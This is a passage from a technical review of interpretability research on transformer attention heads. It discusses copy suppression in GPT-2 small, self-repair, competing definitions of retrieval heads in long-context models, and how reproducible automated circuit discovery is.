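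KL divergence also raises the score of a partial description, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. A description that captured half of every logit change would leave a quarter of the divergence and so score 75%. The 76.9% therefore does not mean that copy suppression accounts for three quarters of what the head writes.

L10H7's score should be compared with the scores of other late heads, not with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied these restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, many also kept more than half of their effect. L10H7 scored highest, so the description fits it best, but part of its score reflects how well late heads do on this test in general. In one version, the researchers also kept contributions that *raise* the logit of the token being read, so an ordinary copying head could score well.

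Even with these reservations, this test is much stricter than the evidence behind most role names. Wang and colleagues had tested the two heads on one kind of sentence and one kind of word, whereas this test required the restricted head to reproduce L10H7's effect on any text, including text where L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse.

### What the rest of the head may do

Most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes, which alone removes 18.9% of the effect. Part of this may be suppression of related words. In 42% of the real cases where L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was another form of the same word. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it mainly lowered the logit of "prison". The test keeps only the direction of the attended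 token, so it discards some of the suppression of related words. McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression, which would be a broader role with a less exact criterion.

The account of the reading side looks almost complete at 95.2%, but this restriction uses the attention weights the model actually produced, so it does not test whether predictions *cause* the attention. A harder test recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token. This preserved 25% of the effect. Adding related words, and adjusting the score of every token in the vocabulary with learned constants, raised this to 61%. The worst failures often involved capitalised words, which suggests that the head gets further information about proper nouns.

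Something else in the residual stream therefore helps direct L10H7's attention, but nobody has identified it. It tends to matter when the prediction does, so it is probably part of copy suppression rather than a sign of an unrelated second role. In IOI sentences, it comes largely from the name movers that predict "Mary".

### Self-repair after ablation

Copy suppression also helps explain why GPT-2 small still solves the IOI task without its name movers. This is an example of self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an earlier one that researchers have removed. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress. They stop lowering the answer's score, which looks like compensation even though neither head has taken over the name movers' role.

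McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The head's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head whose contribution went from −2 to −0.5 would count as a repair of 1.5, even though it would still favour the wrong name. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the repair by later heads.

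The backup name movers account for much of the rest, through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to the name more and copy it. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that predicts "Mary" changed most of the backup heads very little, so they seem to respond to some other part of that output.

The two suppressing heads can also make each other look less important. If L10H7 fails to suppress a token, L11H10 receives a stronger prediction to suppress. Ablating either head alone therefore gives a poor estimate of how much copy suppression the model does.

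The 39% applies to one task in one model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text in several model families. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it rarely made up for the whole loss. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

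Copy suppression is one of several causes of self-repair, and some of the others don't involve attention heads. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could explain about 30% of self-repair. Some self-repair also comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop when that output disappears.

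### Suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues ran their QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most lowered the correct name's score on IOI sentences. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout and with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Such heads can therefore form without dropout or a shared matrix.

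Heads that suppress the wrong name are harder to classify. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative mover in GPT-2 medium, L19H1, gets its queries mostly from different heads than the positive movers do. L10H7 responds to the name movers' prediction, so L19H1 may be doing something else that happens to have a similar output.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for suppressing heads in fully trained Pythia models by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. They chose the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. In the 160M model this was L8H9, which gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At the point in training when the model most often chose the wrong name, L8H9 gave that mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, as the model recovered, that share had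 risen to 85%.

Transplanting the finished head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences. The equivalent transplants closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Replacing one head's weights was enough to reverse the early models' average preference for the wrong name.

One theory McDougall and colleagues considered for why these heads form is that early heads learn to copy indiscriminately and later ones learn to correct them. They suggested checking whether suppression appears alongside copying during training. In the Pythia models, copying appeared before suppression, which fits the theory, but Dahiya and Blondin caution that the order could instead reflect the training data. They also selected heads for their effect on IOI sentences and did not test whether a prediction triggers the suppression or what the heads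 do on other text, so meeting their criterion doesn't show that a head does everything the label might suggest.

Dahiya and Blondin studied two GPT-2 models trained separately at Stanford and found that the main suppressing head was different in each. In both runs, that head became important only after the early period of errors.

### Factual recall, copy regulation and cancelling

Another line of research had described L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that help GPT-2 small recall facts. Its prompts contain a false statement, then repeat it without the last word, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The model can copy "Rome" or recall "Paris". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated the experiment and found that strengthening the two heads' attention fivefold raised the number of factual answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000.

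Factual recall and copy suppression both predict that result, but they differ when the prompt states the truth. Only a head that suppresses copying should then lower the logit of "Paris". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) tested such prompts and found that the share of factual answers fell steadily as the heads' attention increased, to below 70% with a tenfold increase. The subject itself also contained the right answer in 62% of the original prompts. With tenfold attention, the model gave the factual answer in 71% of these and only 23% of the rest, so suppressing "Rome" evidently makes other answers more likely without specifically favoring "Paris".

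The heads that most promoted the false, copied answer were the three name movers and a backup, L10H10. The name movers and the heads that oppose them in IOI therefore both reappear on a task that doesn't involve choosing between two people. L10H7 and L11H10 suppressed the copied answer for every kind of answer tested, though more strongly for some kinds than others. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the copied answer for some kinds and the factual one for others. Their average effect was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed them.

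Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, prefer to call the supposed fact-recalling heads "copy regulators", arguing that the heads penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. The results with true statements in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* count against the claim that they reward copying true information, at least for heads whose attention has been artificially strengthened.

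Other researchers use similar names for heads that meet only part of the definition. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports "copy-suppression" in small models trained to sort lists, where one head copies tokens and another lowers the same tokens' logits. The two heads work in parallel, so the second doesn't receive the first one's prediction as input. It performs only the third step of the mechanism, and seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output more than correct its mistakes.

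*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers", which support the right answer in few-shot prompts, and "cancellers", which lower its logit. Cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less of their attention on the example labels than writers do. Some cancellers may be copy-suppression heads, but lowering the right answer's logit isn't enough to show this, because copy suppression requires the suppressed token to appear earlier in the text. In a task such as naming capitals, the answer may not appear there.

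## Retrieval heads in long-context models

In an IOI sentence, a name mover copies a name from about a dozen tokens back, but a model answering a question about a long report may have to copy a phrase from tens of thousands of tokens back. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed this ability to a small group of heads they named retrieval heads. Later teams kept the name but changed the criterion, so some models, particularly Llama-3.1-8B, now have several competing lists of retrieval heads.

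### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. One of their needles is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

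$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 3 to 6% of heads qualified, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) leaves the cut-off as an adjustable setting.

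Suppose the needle is "Ana parks behind the bakery", each word is one token, and the model repeats the sentence exactly. The table shows which token each of two heads attends to most at each step.

| Token generated | Head A attends to | Copied? | Head B attends to | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "Ana" in the needle | yes | first token of the text | no |
| parks | "parks" in the needle | yes | first token of the text | no |
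| behind | "behind" in the needle | yes | "parks" in the needle | no |
| the | "the" in the haystack | no | first token of the text | no |
| bakery | "bakery" in the needle | yes | "bakery" in the needle | yes |
| Retrieval score | | 0.8 | | 0.2 |

Both heads score above the cut-off on this test. A head that copied one of the five tokens in half of the tests would average 0.1.

Now suppose the model answers "near a local bread shop". Head A attends to "behind" as the model writes "near", and to "bakery" as it writes "bread". These are the right words to attend to, and the head may well supply the answer, but it and every other head score zero because none of the generated tokens appears in the needle. Conversely, a head that attends to "bakery" while the model writes "bakery" still scores, even if its own output does nothing to raise that word's logit.

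Repeated words make the score slightly ambiguous. The published formula uses sets, so a repeated word counts once. But *When Long Helps Short* (2025) counts every occurrence in a worked example, where a head that copies 13 of 17 words scores 0.76. Counting only distinct words would give 11 out of 14, or 0.79.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones and repeated the needle test with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. Models tended to recall part of the needle when only the strongest heads were masked, for example the sandwich but not the park, and they invented answers when more were masked.

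This is a fair test of whether the heads have a causal effect, because the score records only attention and the model's output, and the selected heads could have been irrelevant. The new needles also rule out selection for one particular sentence. But selection and testing used the same task, reciting a sentence, so the result supports the claim that these heads help models recite text but does not show whether they retrieve information more generally.

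Wu and colleagues also masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct on other tasks. On questions about recent news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on maths and general-knowledge questions when the model reasoned step by step, but hardly mattered when it answered immediately. These results show that the heads matter beyond needle tests, but they still fit a copying role, because the news answers came from the articles and the model repeatedly quotes the question when it reasons step by step.

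*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) used NoLiMa, a version of the needle test that is harder to pass by copying. The question and the needle share almost no words, so the model has to work out the connection. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 for overlap with the right answer. Disabling 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' criterion lowered the score to 0.292, while disabling random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads chosen for literal copying therefore contribute to this kind of retrieval, but the model keeps most of its ability without them.

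The results of such comparisons depend partly on how the random heads are chosen. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B by a different criterion and drew their random heads from the same layers. Masking the top 16 retrieval heads lowered the score on a set of long-context tasks from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking 16 random heads gave a median score of 79.3. Masking the top 64 lowered the score to 7.1, but masking 64 random heads also lowered it, to a median of 48.2. Masking that many heads in those layers does damage whatever their role, so a comparison with random heads from the whole network may overstate the importance of retrieval heads.

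### Scoring attention, output or causal effect

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the model copy anything. Their score is the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QR score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \; \sum_{d \in D^*} A^h_{t \to d}$$

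Here $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant documents, and $A^h_{t \to d}$ is the head's attention from question token $t$ to document token $d$. Head A could score well on this measure even when the model paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues also used realistic questions instead of needles to select heads.

They then masked the top 32 heads by each criterion in Llama-3.1-8B and ran the needle test. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely, while masking the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' criterion did much less harm. Wu and colleagues' criterion was therefore worse at identifying which heads matter, even on the test it came from.

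A head can score well on attention to relevant documents while attending even more to irrelevant ones. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compared the relevant document with 49 similar but wrong ones:

$$\text{contrastive score}(h) = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s^-_i/\tau}}$$

The attention to the relevant document is $s^+$, the attention to the $i$th wrong one is $s^-_i$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates them. Suppose there is one wrong document and $\tau$ is 0.1, the value used for Llama. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.50 to the wrong one scores 0.12. A head that gives them 0.20 and 0.02 scores 0.86. The query-focused criterion would rank the first head higher.

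All of these scores depend on where a head attends. Gema and colleagues instead measured what a head writes, using direct logit attribution for each source position. For each head, they summed the contributions to the correct token's logit from positions in the needle, then subtracted the contribution from an equally long stretch of average text elsewhere. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds nothing to the logit of the answer, "Yuki", while another gives "Eiffel Tower" only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit. Disabling the top 50 heads by this score reduced Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa result to zero.

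Since the score measures contributions to the right answer, removing high-scoring heads might lower that answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues checked this by disabling heads that also contribute strongly to the answer but draw on text outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level. Disabling the top-scoring heads barely affected arithmetic or the recall of well-known facts, so the model does not need those heads for everything.

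Results were mixed on two other long-context benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 0.55 to 0.08, but across six models and both benchmarks, the heads chosen by this criterion were the most damaging set in only 6 of 12 cases. On the multi-fact questions, heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' criterion mattered more in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

Other work does not use attention weights. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks heads by their causal effect, then uses activation patching to test whether each of the top 50 is necessary and sufficient. A head must also affect the retrieval task more than it affects three matched control tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) applies the usual 10% cut-off to a different quantity, the share of prompts on which a head retrieves the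 correct answer. "Retrieval heads above 10%" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### How far the lists agree

The table shows how much the lists for the same model overlap. "Copying" is Wu and colleagues' criterion, "query" is Zhang and colleagues', and "contrastive" is Tran and colleagues'.

| Model | Criteria compared | Heads in each list | Shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
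| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying and query (Zhang and colleagues) | 32 | 8 | 0.14 |
| | | 64 | 32 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying and contrastive | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 32 | 16 | 0.33 |
| | | 64 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Query and contrastive | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| | | 32 | 27 | 0.73 |
| | | 64 | 53 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | Copying and contrastive | 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| | | 32 | 19 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Query and contrastive | 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
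| | | 32 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Logit contribution and activation patching | 10 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Logit contribution and activation patching | 10 | 3 | 0.18 |

Two lists of 32 heads drawn at random from Llama's 1,024 would share one head on average, and two lists of 64 would share four. The criteria are clearly related, but the strongest heads under one are often not the strongest under another. Tran and colleagues list the top eight heads under each criterion. In Llama, the copying and query lists share only L16H1. In Mistral, only L18H0 is on all three lists.

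Even under a single criterion, lists of heads would differ somewhat, because each team scores heads on a sample of questions. Zhang and colleagues applied their criterion to three separate samples of 128 questions, producing three lists of 64 Llama heads. Any two of these lists shared 51 to 53 heads, so sampling explains only a small part of the gap between the copying and query lists.

The two teams' results are also hard to reconcile. In Tran and colleagues' lists of 32 heads for Llama, the contrastive list shares 16 heads with the copying list and 27 with the query list, so at least 11 heads must be on both the copying and query lists. Zhang and colleagues found only eight such heads. The teams used different questions to select query-focused heads, which may explain the difference, but it means that naming the criterion is not enough to reproduce a list.

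Small changes to the original criterion also affect which heads are identified as retrieval heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted how often a head's strongest attention fell on the needle, without requiring the attended token to match the generated one. The heads identified this way had a Jaccard overlap with those identified by a stricter copying score of 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B and 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B. The number of retrieval heads found in OLMo also varied between 81 and 95 depending on the text lengths used for detection.

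The distinction between attending and writing also applies to models that process images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads once by whether they attend to the right image and once by whether they write recoverable information about it. The two lists of 100 heads had 35 to 47 in common, depending on the model.

### Heads that are active for one token at a time

Wu and colleagues noticed that some retrieval heads respond only to certain words. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker ones were active only in some contexts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this variation in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. They applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately and compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads.

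In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active per token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. The Jaccard overlap between the active heads and the fixed list averaged 0.35, and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. Lin and colleagues concluded that a fixed list misses much of what happens. When they extended the list to 100 heads, the overlap in Llama fell to 0.12, which they took as evidence that even a broad fixed list omits most of the active heads.

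That last inference is mistaken. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the Jaccard overlap is 13/100, or 0.13. The reported 0.1236 is therefore close to the maximum, so nearly all the active heads were on the longer list. An overlap of 0.35 with the list of 20 means that roughly two thirds of the active heads were on it. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a fixed pool of about a tenth of the network's heads.

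Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads, and needle retrieval collapsed. It fell far less when they masked the same average number of heads from the fixed list. To mask the active heads, they ran the model at each step, noted which heads had attended to the token it produced, masked those heads and generated the token again. The comparison favours the active heads because only they were chosen with knowledge of the answer.

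A fairer comparison used a small trained network to predict the active heads from the model's internal state. The model then answered questions using only the passages that five selected heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of answers exactly right with predicted heads and 39.8% with fixed ones, but Llama-3.2-3B did worse with predicted heads (38.4%) than with fixed ones (42.8%).

### Changes during continued training

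Developers often extend a model's context length by training it further on long texts. Wu and colleagues found that this, like training for chat, largely preserves a model's retrieval heads. The retrieval scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of models derived from it. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which they attributed to different pretraining. The correlation would probably be low anyway, because heads are numbered arbitrarily.

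*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of long-context training. The number of retrieval heads rose, and so did the average score of the heads that already counted as retrieval heads at the start. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding, because heads can keep their ranking while more of them score above a fixed cut-off.

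Across checkpoints, the average score of the initial heads had a mean correlation of 0.79 with results on three long-context benchmarks. Liang and colleagues recommend the score as a way to monitor training that takes little compute. The correlation is weak evidence about what the heads do, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) compared models trained on real and artificial long texts in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*. The more closely a model's retrieval scores resembled those produced by training on real texts, the better it performed. But some artificial texts strengthened mostly the right heads and still gave worse results. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the right retrieval heads seem necessary for good performance but are not sufficient.

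### Overlap with induction heads

An induction head should do well on the original needle test. Once the model has written "Ana", the head would attend to "parks" in the needle, which is also the next token the model will generate. It could copy four of the five needle tokens this way, missing only the first, and score 0.8. Wu and colleagues still distinguish the two types, arguing that induction heads infer a pattern while retrieval heads redirect information according to the context. Bayram also treats them as related but distinct, and does not claim that the heads on his lists are induction heads.

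Ma and colleagues measured the relationship between retrieval heads and induction heads, but they selected retrieval heads by attention from the question to the answer, not by copying. On repeated random tokens, the 16 heads they selected in Llama-3.1-8B had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the rest. The rank correlation between the attention score and the induction score was 0.70 across all 1,024 heads in Llama and 0.45 in Mistral.

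An average of 0.195 across the 16 heads could come from only a few induction heads. Three heads with scores of 0.9 and thirteen with scores of 0.03 would give almost the same figure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads mostly attend to the earlier copy of a question word, as duplicate-token heads do, rather than to the token after it. The same criterion therefore selects heads with different attention patterns in different models.

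These heads must also do more than match words. On 8,000-token NoLiMa texts, passages chosen by the Llama heads led to a score of 34.8, compared with 9.0 for passages chosen by a standard keyword search.

### What their use in memory compression shows

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token for every head in a KV cache. In Llama 2 7B, the cache takes up more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues suggested discarding most of the cache for heads that are not retrieval heads. Several methods, including DuoAttention, RazorAttention and HeadKV, now keep more of the cache for retrieval heads or similar heads than for the rest.

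If a model still works after such compression, the tasks tested didn't require the other heads' memory of distant text. This doesn't establish that the remaining heads copy, because a head that used distant text to track the topic or the speaker would need its memory just as much.

How well the heads perform in practice also does little to settle which list is right. Tran and colleagues used eight Llama heads at a time to rank search results on 15 datasets. The contrastive heads averaged 52.1 out of 100 and the query-focused heads averaged 51.3, although the two lists share only three heads. Heads chosen for copying averaged 50.0, about the same as the 50.2 from using every head in the model.

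Ma and colleagues stored only compressed keys for their 16 heads, which took 1/290 of the memory of the full cache. When the model gets a question, these heads' queries select 2,048 tokens, and the model reads those tokens again with all its heads. On texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 72.1 with this method and 69.4 with the full cache. Four methods that compress the cache before the question is known scored at most 10.3.

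This is strong evidence that the heads' QK circuits can locate relevant text, but it provides no evidence about their OV circuits, because the method stores no values and the heads write nothing from the stored text. Using only the two highest-ranked heads, L2H21 and L2H22, scored about as well as using the full cache. Neither head is among the top eight on any of the three lists Tran and colleagues give for the same model.

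## Whether repeated analyses of one behaviour find the same components

The rival lists of retrieval heads come from teams that used different criteria. Even analysts who use the same model, task and software have to choose settings, and different reasonable settings can produce different circuits. Mahale repeated one analysis thousands of times to measure how much the results vary.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

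Mahale applied a published library for automated circuit discovery to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a task whose circuit Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand. The library's methods score every connection between components by its estimated effect on the task, then keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Mahale's motive was partly legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argued that a circuit is worth filing as evidence only if a second competent analyst would file a compatible one.

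An analyst using the library makes seven choices. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7, of which 6 worked |
| What replaces the signal in a removed connection | 7 |
| Source of the altered sentences, for the 5 replacement methods that need one | 4 |
| Measure of how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour | 4 |
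| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

The working options give 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 circuits.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. The statement gave the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads over the model's components (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the share of all pairs of analyses whose statements differ:

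$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late layers, $F$ would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

The actual figure was 73.2%, and the maximum possible was about 89%, which an even split among the nine statements would have given. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposed that evidence should count as fit to file only if the most common statement has a share of at least 80%, or 95% under a stricter version. The share for the IOI circuits is far below both thresholds.

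### How much of the disagreement is about size

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and only 1% of pairs had an overlap above 0.8.

The low overlap comes largely from differences in circuit size. The settings produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections, and a set of 10 can't have a Jaccard overlap above 0.001 with a set of 10,000, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Based on the number of circuits of each size, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so the overlap in those pairs could not have exceeded 4%. The median therefore doesn't show that circuits of similar size would be nearly disjoint.

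Circuit size also explains most of the contradiction between the two leading statements. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the statement "early layers, distributed", and they account for 87% of the analyses behind it.

Mahale ran several controls, which show how far the disagreement falls when analysts standardise one choice or when every circuit has the same size.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
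|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Same replacement method | 70.1% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

No single choice accounts for the disagreement. Of the analyst's choices, the performance measure matters most, but analysts who all used the same measure would still contradict each other more often than not. Fixing the circuit's size reduces the disagreement much more, but size results from the other settings, and an analyst can't simply know the right size in advance.

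The 27.5% averages over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. Pairs of same-sized circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, because each circuit touches so much of the network that only one statement is possible. Among smaller circuits, about 45% of same-sized pairs led to different statements. The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Up to 200 connections, the discovered circuits agreed with each other more than random ones did. From 500 to 2,000, they agreed less, because random sets that large nearly always lead to the same statement. Circuit discovery does find something real, but the averages overstate its reliability at some sizes and understate it at others.

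The analyses that produced a result are also a skewed sample. Nearly all the analyses that measured what the model loses without the circuit produced a result, but only 22% of those that measured what the circuit can do alone did. As a result, 52% of the circuits came from one of the four measures. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a smaller scale with Pythia-160M.

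### Why connections overlap less than heads

GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLPs) but 32,491 connections. A head in layer 9 can receive signals from 118 sources: the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLPs. Each source can feed the head's queries, keys or values, so the head has 354 possible incoming connections.

Two analysts can agree on every head and still disagree about most connections. Suppose both name heads A, B and C. One reports that A feeds B's values, B feeds C's queries, and C feeds the output. The other reports that A feeds B's keys, B feeds C's keys, and C feeds the output. Of the five distinct connections they report, only the one from C to the output appears in both analyses, an overlap of 0.2.

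Comparing connections is stricter than comparing components because the circuits must match in the routes information takes as well as in the heads that handle it. When several routes serve the same function, a search may keep any of them, and small differences in settings can change which one it keeps. Comparing components can be too lenient, especially for large circuits. In Mahale's simulations, 1,000 randomly chosen connections touched all 156 components, so two random circuits of that size would agree perfectly on components.

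### Different circuits with the same accuracy

Mahale's results leave open whether different circuits describe different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that different circuits often describe the same mechanism. They kept the method and the task (copying a token from an earlier sequence) fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. Four conditions each drew words from a different range of frequency in the training data, and a fifth sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models.

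They used ACDC, a search method that tests connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's signal with the signal from an altered prompt and discards the connection if the model's predictions barely change.

Two samples from the same frequency range gave different circuits. Their average overlap was 0.80 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion), while random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01. Changing the frequency range lowered the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

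The differences had little effect on accuracy. A circuit from one sample did almost exactly as well on prompts from another, with 99.0 to 101.7% of the accuracy it had on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues then examined which connections were responsible:

- In models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
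- Connections that appeared in only one condition could not do the task at all by themselves, and only about 1% of them recurred in all three samples.
- When added to the connections common to all five conditions, those same connections helped on other frequency ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own.

Circuits that looked specialised for rare or common words were not specialised in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

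The core shared by the circuits in every condition contains heads with familiar roles, including all 25 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model that met the usual attention criterion for induction. Much of the useful information is in the list of components. In the same model, a circuit with only the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 12%, but keeping every outgoing connection from the same components raised it to about 97%. A test that keeps whole heads can therefore make an incomplete list of connections look nearly perfect.

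Role labels were more stable than connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues recomputed each head's attention on new samples, 77 to 87% of heads kept their label, depending on the model. That is well above the 31 to 52% agreement expected by chance between two sets of labels in the same proportions. However, the test was fairly easy because only the random words changed, not the network or the cut-offs.

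The 86.9% agreement between their two criteria for induction is much weaker evidence, because most of the heads that kept their label meet neither criterion.

### Where the two studies conflict

Mahale considered the possibility that the 7,561 circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, and rejected it. The argument rests on which sentences each circuit gets right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, in that both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa:

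$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of sentences would agree on 82% by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 82% and 1 if they fail on exactly the same sentences.

Mahale's circuits had an average kappa of 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got wrong gave almost no information about another's errors. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not versions of a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for pairs of circuits from the same frequency range, and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different ranges. But they concluded that the circuits carry out the same computation, and attributed the differing errors to noise in the search.

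Kappa shows that the circuits make different errors, but this could happen even if one mechanism produced all the right answers, so kappa can't resolve this disagreement. For example, two circuits could contain the same main route but leave out different minor connections, and then fail on different borderline sentences.

The evidence from accuracy is also incomplete, because two mechanisms that both solve a task will do well on each other's prompts even if they work differently. To check that their methods could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. As expected, circuits for one rule did not help with the other. But the two rules also required different answers, so this control doesn't show that the methods would distinguish two mechanisms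 that produce the same answer.

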